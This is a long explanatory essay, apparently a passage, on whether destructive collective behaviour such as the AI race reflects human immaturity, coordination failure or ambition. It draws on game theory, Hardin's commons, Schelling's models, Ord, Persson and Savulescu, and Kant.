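# Coordination failure or immaturity: why people collectively do destructive things, and what that means for the AI race

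## Why groups do what almost none of their members want

When a group does harm that few of its members want, is the fault in the members or in their situation? People have asked this about depleted fisheries and arms races, and they now ask it about the race among companies and governments to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the competitors in that race have called for a slower pace.

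There are three common explanations for why groups do what almost none of their members want. The immaturity diagnosis is that people have too little foresight, self-control or concern for others, and that humanity's power has grown faster than its character. The coordination diagnosis is that the harm comes from the situation the actors are in, and would continue even if they were all mature and well-meaning. The ambition diagnosis is that some actors want what the AI race can bring them and prefer racing to shared restraint, so the harm is less unwanted than it looks.

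The debate over whether to change people or their circumstances is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds one side of it in Plato, whose Socrates held that people who understood their own good would see that injustice never serves it. Thomas Hobbes took the other side in *Leviathan* (1651). He took self-interest as given and proposed a sovereign strong enough to make it against people's interest to attack their neighbours.

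### Ten herders

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each is considering adding one more animal. An extra animal is worth 10 units to its owner but does 20 units of damage to the grass, which the herders share equally at 2 each. The owner comes out 8 ahead. The other nine lose 18 in total, so the group is 10 worse off. If all ten add an animal, each gains 10 but loses 20 to the combined damage, so everyone ends up 10 worse off than before.

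Foreseeing this outcome does not help any single herder, because adding an animal leaves its owner 8 better off whatever the others do. If all nine neighbours have added animals, a herder who holds back loses 18, and adding one cuts the loss to 10. If none of them has, adding one turns 0 into 8. The herders who add animals also come out ahead at first. When four have done so, each of the four is still 2 ahead, and that gain disappears only when a fifth adds one.

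This is a collective action problem: each member makes a sensible choice, but together those choices produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached by cooperating. Garrett Hardin made the herders famous in a 1968 essay. The arithmetic above is simplified. A real pasture can support some animals with almost no harm, so "restraint" here means keeping the herd at its present size, not leaving the field empty.

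Whether adding an animal pays depends on the number of herders. With *n* herders, the animal's owner nets 10 − 20/*n*. A sole herder would lose 10 by adding it, and one of two herders would break even, but with three or more the extra animal pays. David Hume noticed the pattern in his *Treatise* of 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but among a thousand people, each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

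Whether a group has a collective action problem also depends on whom one counts as a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses climate change as an example. It is a collective action problem among nations, which last for centuries, because every nation ends up worse off than if all had cut their emissions. It is not one among living individuals, because today's old and rich lose little themselves and leave most of the harm to people who come later. When the people causing the harm are not the people suffering it, there may be no shared loss to avoid, and comparing them to trapped herders would make them seem less to blame than they are.

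### Three games that end in a race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest models have two players with two options each. Here the options are to restrain or to race, and racing can mean adding an animal, building a missile or rushing out an AI system. The table gives one player's payoff in each case. The games are symmetric, so the other player's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

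| Game | Both restrain | Both race | Racing alone | Restraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Both racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and convict the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's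 *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the payoffs need not stand for selfish interests. Players who rationally pursue any goals at all can each end up with less of what they want. The ten herders are in a larger version of this game.

The assurance game differs from it by a single swap: joint restraint now pays 4, and racing alone pays 3. That is enough to create a second equilibrium. If the other player restrains, restraint is the best reply, and if the other races, racing is. Everything therefore hangs on what each expects. Let *p* be the chance that the other player restrains. Then

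- restraining pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and
- racing pays 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, which happens when *p*, the probability that the other player restrains, is above one half. A player who thinks the probability is lower than that should race, even though they still prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

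The 50% threshold is specific to these payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if they catch a stag together, and either can instead catch a hare worth 3, whatever the partner does. Hunting the stag is then the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to turn up. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so assumes a 50% chance, goes after the hare.

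In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 3*p* for restraint and 1 + 3*p* for racing. Racing is better by 1 at every level of trust, so even a player who is certain that the other will show restraint gains by racing.

In deadlock the players prefer the joint race to joint restraint, 3 to 2. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the superpowers as an example: if Washington and Moscow both prefer an arms race to arms control, no agreement can leave both of them better off. He also cites a warning from the international relations scholar Harrison Wagner that analysts are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma. When they see conflict, they should suspect deadlock first, before asking why a mutual interest went unrealised. This advice is not evidence that deadlocks are common.

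Oye adds that one such player is enough to make both race. When a player with deadlock payoffs faces one with assurance payoffs, the deadlock player races out of ambition, whatever the other does. The assurance player would have liked joint restraint best, but sees this and races in self-protection, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

An observer who sees only the race cannot tell which of the three games the players are in. What the players say doesn't settle it either, because in all three games each player does better when the other restrains, and so has a reason to recommend restraint. Their responses to a change in terms are more informative. Players in an assurance game will stop once they are confident that the other will stop. Players in a prisoner's dilemma will not, but both would accept an agreement that reliably punished racing, since it would raise each player's payoff from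 1 to 3. Players in a deadlock would reject the same agreement even if the enforcement were perfect.

Writers on the AI race model it as different games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it presents as a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, see a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round's payoffs have the deadlock ordering, and only the risk that builds up over many rounds can make a joint race the worse outcome.

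### Two meanings of "coordination failure"

Economists mostly use "coordination failure" in a narrow sense. In his encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, Tyran applies the term to players who have settled in the worse of two equilibria, as when both race in the assurance game. This can happen even without a conflict of interest, because each player is uncertain about what the other will do. He uses "miscoordination" for players who fail to reach any equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in *When and Why?* that researchers in their field use "coordination failure" in both senses.

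Parties who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. The researchers trained one on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works when everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

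In the broad sense, a coordination failure is any case in which a group misses an outcome that all its members prefer because their choices don't line up. This includes the prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026) uses the broad sense in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counting both overgrazed commons and bank runs as cases where "individual rationality produces collective harm". Philosophers often object to this usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "coordination problem" for cases where the parties lack information, and uses "collective action problem" for cases where their interests conflict. From here on, "coordination failure" has the broad sense unless noted otherwise.

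The difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma matters most when people can talk to each other. In one laboratory stag hunt that Devetag and Ortmann review, two players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risky option, 800 for playing safe, and nothing for taking the risk alone. The risk was therefore worth taking only if the partner was more than 80% likely to take it too. Without communication, coordination failure was widespread. A message from one player to the other reduced it, and messages in both directions eliminated it. After reviewing many such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure in the narrow sense is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Their conclusion does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking their own.

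### What "mature" can mean

People usually call someone mature if they are patient, look ahead, control their impulses and care about others, and psychologists define maturity similarly. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* (Chen, Chiciu and Geleto, 2026) divides it into three parts, following Laurence Steinberg and Elizabeth Cauffman. Temperance is control over impulse and aggression, and a young person who agrees with the statement "People who get me angry better watch out" scores low on it. Perspective means thinking about long-term consequences and being considerate of others. Responsibility means being self-reliant and able to resist peer pressure.

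These traits affect the games differently. More foresight wouldn't help the ten herders, who can all see that the pasture will end up bare. More self-control would help little, since nobody adds the animal out of anger. Both traits could matter a great deal to real herders who had misjudged the damage or acted on a grudge, but then the arithmetic would no longer describe their problem. Resistance to peer pressure can hurt a player in the assurance game, where the best reply is to do what one expects the other player to do, and a player who stubbornly restrains alone gets 0.

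Patience matters when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma shows restraint as long as the other does, and races forever after a betrayal. A player who betrays gains 1 at once (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If a player values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, and restraint is worthwhile when *d* is at least one third. That threshold is not demanding, but it assumes that every betrayal is detected. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, Dasdan's condition raises the required *d* to about 83% with these payoffs. How patient the players must be therefore depends on how well they can monitor each other, which is a feature of their situation.

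Concern for others acts more directly, because it changes the payoffs, but it does not remove every psychological obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people so dislike others living off their contributions that they may hold back even when contributing would benefit them. Whether the resulting failure counts as immaturity depends on whether one sees this reaction as pettiness or ordinary self-respect. The entry therefore treats a free rider problem as a product of both the payoff structure and the psychology of the people in it, so immaturity and coordination failure can both be diagnosed in a single case.

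All these traits belong to individual people, and Chen and colleagues used questionnaires in which young offenders reported on their own habits. Anyone who calls a company, a government or a species immature is arguing by analogy. Some people who do so mean that it lacks collective maturity, the ability of institutions and groups to make joint commitments and keep them. A fisheries treaty with inspectors would count as maturity in that sense even if every captain who signed it were greedy and short-tempered. Someone who means only this by calling humanity immature does not disagree with the coordination diagnosis.

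## The case that humanity is too immature for its power

Most people who call humanity immature mean that its character lags dangerously behind its power, not just that it has too few treaties. People were making this complaint long before the AI race.

### From ethical infants to technological adolescents

General Omar Bradley (1948), Chief of Staff of the US Army, spoke about the atomic bomb to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November 1948. "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants," he said in his *Armistice Day Address*. He thought that science had outrun people's capacity to control it, and that the world had many scientists but too few men of God. Three weeks later, a writer in The Spectator (1948), a British weekly, quoted the passage and remarked that people had said similar things rather often before, but not always with such authority.

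Bradley blamed some people more than others, saying that humanity was in danger of being trapped "by its moral adolescents". He accused a former wartime ally, plainly the Soviet Union, of ambitions that thrived on tension. He also complained that an American offer to hand the secret of the bomb to the United Nations had failed because it came with a demand for worldwide inspection. He attributed America's own rearmament to fear of what reckless nations might do. He therefore described immaturity, ambition and arming in self-defence, but did not weigh them against each other.

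The American astronomer Carl Sagan treated immaturity as a stage that a species might outgrow. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1978 magazine essay, he estimated that the galaxy might hold a million civilisations capable of radio astronomy, though he called the figure little better than a guess. He argued that any civilisation whose signal reached Earth would probably be far more advanced than ours, and so would have survived "the period of technological adolescence we are now passing through". Its message would prove that survival is possible, even before anyone decoded it. No such message has arrived, so it remains conjecture that this stage exists and that a species can outgrow it.

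Sagan was more specific about the causes in his television series *Cosmos* (1980), where he listed the "dangerous evolutionary baggage" that people carry: aggression, submission to leaders and hostility to outsiders. He contrasted this with compassion, love for children and the desire to learn from history, and left open which would prevail.

In *The Precipice*, a book about risks that could destroy humanity's long-term future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) compares humanity's age to a stage of human life. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. If the million years were a human life of eighty, humanity would now be sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". The result depends on the lifespan chosen, though. Compared with *Homo erectus*, which lasted almost two million years, humanity would be about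 eight. Compared with the billion years for which Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable, it would be six days old. The calculation gives a sense of how much future there is to lose, but it doesn't measure anyone's character.

Ord bases his case on what people have done with their power since 1945. He writes that "humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. His best guess is that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, and he puts the existential risk in this century at about one in six. He expects it to keep rising if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. He lists coordination separately from maturity, so he is not blaming character alone.

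Ord also writes of "civilizational virtues and vices", in a passage quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025). Ord asks the reader to picture humanity as one agent, made up of everyone who ever lives, and to judge whether that agent is prudent or patient. A civilisation that used up its soil in three generations would be impatient, even if every farmer in it saved carefully for old age.

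Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed Sagan's image for the title of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and he strongly doubts that "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to use it. His doubt there is about systems, not people. Towards the end he describes a trap. If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, even simple rules struggle to pass. For these reasons he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable. He returned to the subject in later essays on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety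 work can keep up.

Yet Amodei also writes that survival will depend on "our character and our determination as a species". His essay contains all three diagnoses, as does Bradley's speech. His remedies are a better guide to what he thinks is wrong. They include laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, export controls on chips, and common legal rules for companies in democracies, none of which requires anyone to become a better person. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei also runs one of the competitors, and the argument that others would build the technology anyway is convenient for a company that plans to keep building it.

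### Minds made for small groups

*Unfit for the Future* (2012), by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, offers an explanation of why people would be unfit for their power, which metaphors about age do not. It is the most developed argument that the fault lies in ordinary people.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in an essay also called *Unfit for the future*, argue that human moral dispositions evolved to suit life in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools, which is how people lived for most of the species' 150,000 years or so. Evolution favoured people who cared for kin and neighbours, repaid help, distrusted strangers and worried more about the near future than the distant future. Someone with a spear could hurt only those within reach, so a morality that mainly forbade direct harm to people nearby covered most of what could go wrong.

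The dispositions are still with us, but technology has extended what people can do. Persson and Savulescu stress that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Any driver could kill several pedestrians on the way to work, but hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save several lives. Better tools increase the damage one malicious person can do. They also let millions of seemingly harmless people do damage together, with each person's share too small to notice. A man who would never pollute his neighbour's well feels no guilt about his car's exhaust, because his contribution to global warming is imperceptible and most of its victims are strangers, many not yet born.

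Persson and Savulescu argue that goodwill and reciprocity may be enough to save a common pasture in a small village, where herders know one another, can see who cheats and can tell what their own restraint achieves. Among billions of people, those conditions are absent, so the only ones who will hold back voluntarily are those who care about distant strangers or think it unfair to take more than their share.

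The example of the ten herders supports Persson and Savulescu here. An extra animal leaves its owner 8 better off and costs the nine neighbours 18 in total. Suppose the owner counts each unit of a neighbour's loss as *w* units of his own. He will add the animal if 8 is greater than 18*w*, so he holds back only when *w* is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. For *n* herders the threshold is (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 0.25 for three herders and just under 0.5 for a thousand. Herders in larger groups therefore need more concern for each neighbour to hold back, but if Persson and Savulescu are right about evolution, people feel less concern for each other in larger groups.

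Short-sightedness can ruin a pasture even when it has only one owner. If an additional animal is worth 10 to a sole herder now but causes 20 in damage ten years later, he bears all of that damage himself. He will still add the animal if he gives a loss in ten years less than half the weight of a loss today. The immaturity diagnosis is correct in a case like this, and better coordination can't help because he has nobody to make a treaty with.

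Persson and Savulescu doubt that governments can supply the foresight that citizens lack. In a passage quoted by the philosophy student Alexander Andersson (2014), they write that human beings do not naturally have the moral psychology to deal with their new problems, and that liberal democracy could not overcome this deficiency. Elected politicians answer to voters who share the same dispositions, and a party that asks those voters to make sacrifices now for foreigners and future generations is likely to lose.

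They conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, meaning stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. Moral education has not kept pace with technology despite thousands of years of practice, so they want research into drugs, genetic methods and other biomedical means to supplement it. Humanity may be too immature for its power even if none of these methods would work.

A weakness of this diagnosis is that moral attitudes have changed much faster than genes can. Ord points to the growing recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities, and to a marked shift away from accepting violence in social life, and he credits reformers and activists. People with the same evolved psychology have evidently held very different views about who counts morally, so human sympathy can extend further than the story about small groups suggests. Persson and Savulescu can answer that the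 progress is real but too slow. That is a weaker claim than saying humans are unfit by nature, and it makes the case depend on how fast technology advances.

### People, leaders and institutions

"Humanity is immature" can mean that ordinary people, their leaders, or the institutions they act through are immature. Writers often switch between these claims, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Ord's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much the claims can differ.

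On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. The temperature inside was between 45 and 60°C, and men were fainting from carbon dioxide. In a rage, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the flotilla's three other submarines, the consent of the captain and the political officer would have been enough. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, so Savitsky needed his consent too. Arkhipov refused and calmed him down.

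The leaders were trying to avoid a war. President Kennedy had agreed to attack Cuba at once if a U-2 spy plane was lost there, but when the Soviets shot one down, he called off the attack. One of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's generals had ordered the shot against explicit instructions, and Khrushchev hurried to announce the withdrawal of his missiles partly because he wasn't sure he could prevent another such incident. The Americans did not know that Cuba held more than ninety tactical nuclear weapons, ready for use against an invasion fleet. Ord estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war.

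Savitsky's outburst might count as immaturity, though few people would have kept their temper in that heat. Kennedy and Khrushchev had helped create the crisis, but both showed restraint during its worst days. Much of the danger came from how their forces were organised. Officers at sea could fire a nuclear weapon without authorisation from Moscow, commanders on land disobeyed orders, and neither government knew what the other had deployed or could control. Arkhipov's good judgement may have prevented a catastrophe, but the Soviet navy had no procedure for putting someone like him on every submarine.

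Persson and Savulescu's claim is about ordinary people. Bradley's "moral adolescents" seem to be mainly the leaders of one country, and Amodei's sentence is about institutions. Barack Obama made the claim about institutions at Hiroshima in 2016, in a passage that Ord quotes: "Technological progress without an equivalent progress in human institutions can doom us." In the next sentence, Obama also called for a moral revolution.

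A survey showing that voters neglect the distant future would support the claim about ordinary people, but an institution might still be able to plan for fifty years, because institutions can be designed to make up for their members' weaknesses. Sandberg gives the example of science, where shared procedures slowly weed out the mistakes of biased and fallible researchers.

### Maturity as a property of institutions

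The usual criticism of the immaturity diagnosis is that decent, far-sighted people would still race if their situation rewarded it. Someone who thinks that institutions are the immature part can accept this and ask why the situation has not changed. Ord argues similarly that the gravest risks require more coordination, across the world and across generations, than people have achieved so far. These risks also allow no second chance, so people cannot learn to manage them by trial and error. He concludes that humanity must build institutions that prevent such a catastrophe from happening even once.

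An institution can be immature in a fairly literal sense even when its members are not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit illustrate this in *Group Agency* (2011) with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors of an AI company must decide whether to delay a release. They agree that the company should delay if and only if the system is dangerous and a delay would make it safer.

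| | Is the system dangerous? | Would delay make it safer? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, and none needs to be selfish or impatient. Yet different majorities hold that the system is dangerous, that a delay would help, and that the company should not delay. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, whether majority voting or another, can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question.

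The board can avoid this problem by giving up one of those conditions. It could vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow. It would then delay, even though two of its three directors oppose delaying. List and Pettit regard a group that can keep its judgements consistent in this way, and act on them, as an agent in its own right. They don't need to assume a group mind, and Sandberg describes their model as still explaining the group through its individual members. On this account, an immature institution is one that lacks the procedures to form a consistent view, stand by it and act on it, and replacing its directors with kinder people would not supply those procedures.

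States have no government above them. International relations scholars call this anarchy, which in their usage does not mean disorder. In *People, States and Fear* (1983), Barry Buzan argued that anarchy comes in degrees of maturity. In an immature anarchy, each state recognises no legitimate authority except its own, and relations are a continual struggle for dominance. In a mature anarchy, states that are stable at home accept one another's right to exist, follow shared rules of conduct and consider how their defences look to their neighbours. Norway and Sweden come close to this today, as neither rules the other or arms against it.

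Buzan's idea helps defenders of the immaturity diagnosis because it defines maturity by how states treat one another. By this definition, states can mature without a world government or any improvement in human nature. They can also be mature with some neighbours and not with others, which fits the facts better than assigning one level of maturity to the whole species.

### A species is not a person

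Critics can say that calling humanity reckless, as one might call an adolescent reckless, is a category mistake. An adolescent is a single person with one memory and one life to plan, whereas humanity is about eight billion people who disagree and have no institution that decides for all of them. The mistake is also politically harmful, because "we are immature" spreads the blame over everyone, including the great majority who have never had a say in building a missile or an AI system.

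Sandberg argues that a civilisation can have a character, and answers two opposite objections. The first is that the laws of economics, sociology or game theory might determine how humanity behaves collectively, whatever individuals intend, so that nobody could call the result a virtue or a vice. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he replies that much of history comes from new ideas, which nobody can predict, and that a few people can sometimes change the whole system. His example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where particular people with different ideas set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The second objection is that human affairs might be too chaotic to show any character. Sandberg replies that institutions create enough regularity for large groups to deliberate and act on their decisions.

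He then concedes that humanity's capacity to govern itself is questionable at present, because its institutions have too little control over what states do. If he is right, humanity is hardly an agent at all, so it can't be an immature one. Defenders can answer that small children are hardly agents either, since they are still developing the ability to govern themselves. The comparison is limited, because children grow up by default, usually with adults around to stop them from getting themselves killed, while nothing guarantees that a species will mature. The only adults in Sagan's version are aliens, and no one has heard from any.

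Ord writes that one could regard civilisational virtues as morally fundamental, or simply as a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. The objection that humanity is not a single agent doesn't defeat the second, more modest reading, since a doctor can speak of a weak immune system without thinking that it has a will. Nor does it defeat Buzan's argument, which is about relations among states. List and Pettit's account of group agency applies to companies, courts and governments, which have procedures for reaching decisions, but the species as a whole has no such procedures.

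### Does "immature" explain anything?

The immaturity explanation can become circular when it is applied to institutions rather than people. If collective maturity means the ability to make and keep joint commitments, then saying that humanity fails to coordinate because it is immature just means that it fails to coordinate because it is bad at coordinating. This has the same flaw as the explanation Molière mocked, in which a doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

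One reply is that a lack of ability can explain a failure if there is separate evidence of that lack. "She lost the match because she is unfit" is informative if someone measured her heart rate beforehand. Similarly, an observer could check before any crisis whether a group of states has inspectors with a right of entry, courts whose rulings governments obey, and treaties that survive a change of leader. If groups that do well on such measures later manage new dangers better, collective maturity helps explain why.

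The evidence would also have to show that maturity carries over from one problem to another, and the record doesn't clearly support this. Sandberg lists the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case in which the world did coordinate. Many of the same governments then spent decades failing to agree on comparable cuts in carbon dioxide, so a general lack of maturity can't account for the difference. Two features of the situation, the cost of substitutes and the number of producers, are more likely explanations.

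Another reply is that maturity involves more than coordination, since a group can coordinate perfectly on something foolish or cruel. Sandberg notes that a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, might be able to reduce risk and still be profoundly unvirtuous. He also distinguishes a totalitarian state that happens to be peaceful from a civilisation with the virtue of peace, which settles its conflicts without violence. On his account, a mature civilisation also seeks the truth about itself, admits that it can be wrong and waits when waiting is wise.

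With those qualities added, the immaturity diagnosis is no longer circular, and it differs from the coordination diagnosis about whether an agreement would be enough. If every government and AI company signed an agreement tomorrow and kept it, the main problem would be over according to the coordination diagnosis. Someone who thinks humanity is immature would still want to know whether they had agreed on the right thing, and whether they would notice if they hadn't.

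## The case that well-meaning actors are trapped by their situation

Defenders of the coordination diagnosis can agree that people are short-sighted and quarrelsome. They deny that curing those faults would end the destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every actor would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.
2. An actor who holds back alone loses by it.
3. Nothing binds the others to hold back.
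4. So each actor races.
5. Better actors in the same position would face the same choice, so replacing the present ones would change little.

The argument depends most on premise 2, that holding back alone is a loss, because this has to be true of the replacements as well. It is false for a herder who cares enough about his neighbours, because by his own standards he loses nothing when he holds back alone. If all the herders were like him, the pasture would survive.

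The case that well-meaning actors are trapped is stronger when holding back alone would sacrifice something that good people also care about. Suppose the directors of a careful AI company believe that a careless rival will take the lead if they stop. Even if they have no interest in profit, they may conclude that stopping would make the world less safe, and the more they care about the world, the more this will worry them. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka asked whether even morally perfect people would escape such problems. But the directors could be wrong about their rival, and every company can easily believe that it is the careful one.

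Step 4 doesn't follow from the three premises alone, since players in an assurance game may hold back if they trust each other enough. The argument therefore works only if the players face a prisoner's dilemma or don't trust each other enough. It also depends on premise 1, which is false for players in a deadlock.

### Devils and consciences

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that people could form a workable state without being morally good. He wrote that the problem is soluble "even for a race of devils, granted that they have intelligence". Each devil wants general laws for its own protection but secretly hopes to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these selfish inclinations against one another, so that the devils restrain each other and the outcome is the same as if none of them had bad intentions.

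If Kant is right, people of bad character can still cooperate. The coordination diagnosis depends on a different claim, that good character is not enough to produce cooperation, and Kant's devils are not evidence for it. The devils are also not immature in every respect, since they have the foresight to see that they need laws.

Kant proposed a different solution for relations between states. He feared that a world state would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy, so he hoped for a federation of republics that would voluntarily obey a common law. According to Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism*, he also held that statesmen have a moral duty to seek the conditions for peace. His account of peace between states therefore relies more on duty than his account of how devils could found a state.

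*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) argues that appeals to conscience can do harm. The paper is mainly about population growth and uses the herders as an illustration. If a government asks people to have fewer children, those who ignore the request will have more descendants than those who comply. If children take after their parents, whether through genes or upbringing, a smaller share of each generation will be willing to comply. Hardin thought the same would happen whenever society asked people to spare a shared resource out of conscience.

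This process depends on how faithfully children copy their parents. Suppose couples who ignore the request have ten children each, but only one child in five grows up to share their view. Each couple then leaves two like-minded children, and the group doesn't grow. Hardin quoted an estimate that the change might take hundreds of generations. Selection can work much faster on companies, since a firm that gives up revenue for the common good may lose its investors within a year or two.

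Hardin also objected to what such an appeal does to the person who hears it. He is told openly that he'll be condemned as an irresponsible citizen if he refuses, but he also senses that if he agrees, people will privately think him a simpleton who let himself be shamed into standing aside while they carried on. Hardin wanted to replace these appeals with "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His examples included bank robbery, which nobody tries to prevent by appealing to the robbers' sense of responsibility, and parking, which cities ration with meters and fines. Taxes are also compulsory, because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience.

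Hardin's subtitle nonetheless says that the population problem requires "a fundamental extension in morality". He seems to have meant that people should accept compulsion in matters they considered private, above all how many children to have. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, largely without such compulsion, as schooling, contraception and city life changed how many children parents wanted. Hardin was too quick to assume that the private incentive to have children would stay the same.

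In a 1969 reply to Hardin, the political scientist Beryl Crowe argued that mutual coercion works only if people share enough values to agree on a rule, the state can enforce it, and officials keep protecting the resource once the public has stopped watching. Crowe doubted that any of these conditions held, and thought that a state could not go on coercing people if about a tenth of them actively resisted, and that regulatory agencies tend to end up serving the industries they regulate. Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize for her work on shared resources, objected instead that communities often make and enforce such rules themselves.

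### Bareheaded hockey players

Hardin's herders know they are damaging the pasture, but the American economist Thomas Schelling studied a wider range of cases in which people's separate choices add up to something none of them wanted. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) starts from a magazine report on why professional ice hockey players would not wear helmets, even after a blow from a stick had injured the brain of one of their stars. Bobby Hull, another star, blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule from their opponents. In the economist Paul Ormerod's version, a leading player answered, "I don't because the other guys don't."

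Yet when players voted in secret, they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). A rule puts no player at a disadvantage, because his opponents have to wear helmets too, and a secret ballot lets him vote for safety without looking timid. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he liked the example because everyone in it might wish to be compelled to do what they would not do individually. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979 without first having to rid players of vanity or fear of ridicule, which are plausible signs of immaturity.

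Better manners can also fail to help. Schelling (1974) wrote in *On the Ecology of Micromotives* that whoever invented traffic signals must have noticed that goodwill and self-discipline could not keep a busy crossing in order. Courteous travellers lost time waiting for each other, and some who wrongly thought it was their turn collided.

In his best-known case, from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling simulated members of two groups who move house depending on who lives near them. To see how their choices can build on one another, suppose a simplified street has ten blue households and ten green ones, and every blue household is content with this even mix. The least tolerant would leave if the blue share fell below 50 percent, the next if it fell below 45, the next below 40, and so on down to the most tolerant, which would stay at 5 percent.

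Now the most tolerant household moves away for a job, and a green one replaces it. The blue share falls to 45 percent, so the household that wanted 50 leaves. That brings the share down to 40, and the household that wanted 45 leaves. If green households keep moving in, the process continues until no blue household remains, although none of the ten wanted a blue majority.

An outsider who saw only the all-green street might conclude that its former residents hated their neighbours. Schelling warned that one usually can't infer individual motives from the overall pattern. He also warned against assuming that a stable result is a good one. Schelling (1978) remarked in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, but "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right".

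The warning about motives also applies to the coordination diagnosis. A model in which mild preferences produce segregation is not evidence that they did so in any actual city. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Similarly, a game in which peaceful players end up racing does not establish that the players in a real race are peaceful.

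### Waltz on curing war by improving people

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, examined the same dispute as it applies to war. His *Man, the State and War* (1959) sorted explanations of war into three "images" according to where they put the main cause: in human nature and behaviour, in the internal structure of states, or in the anarchy among states.

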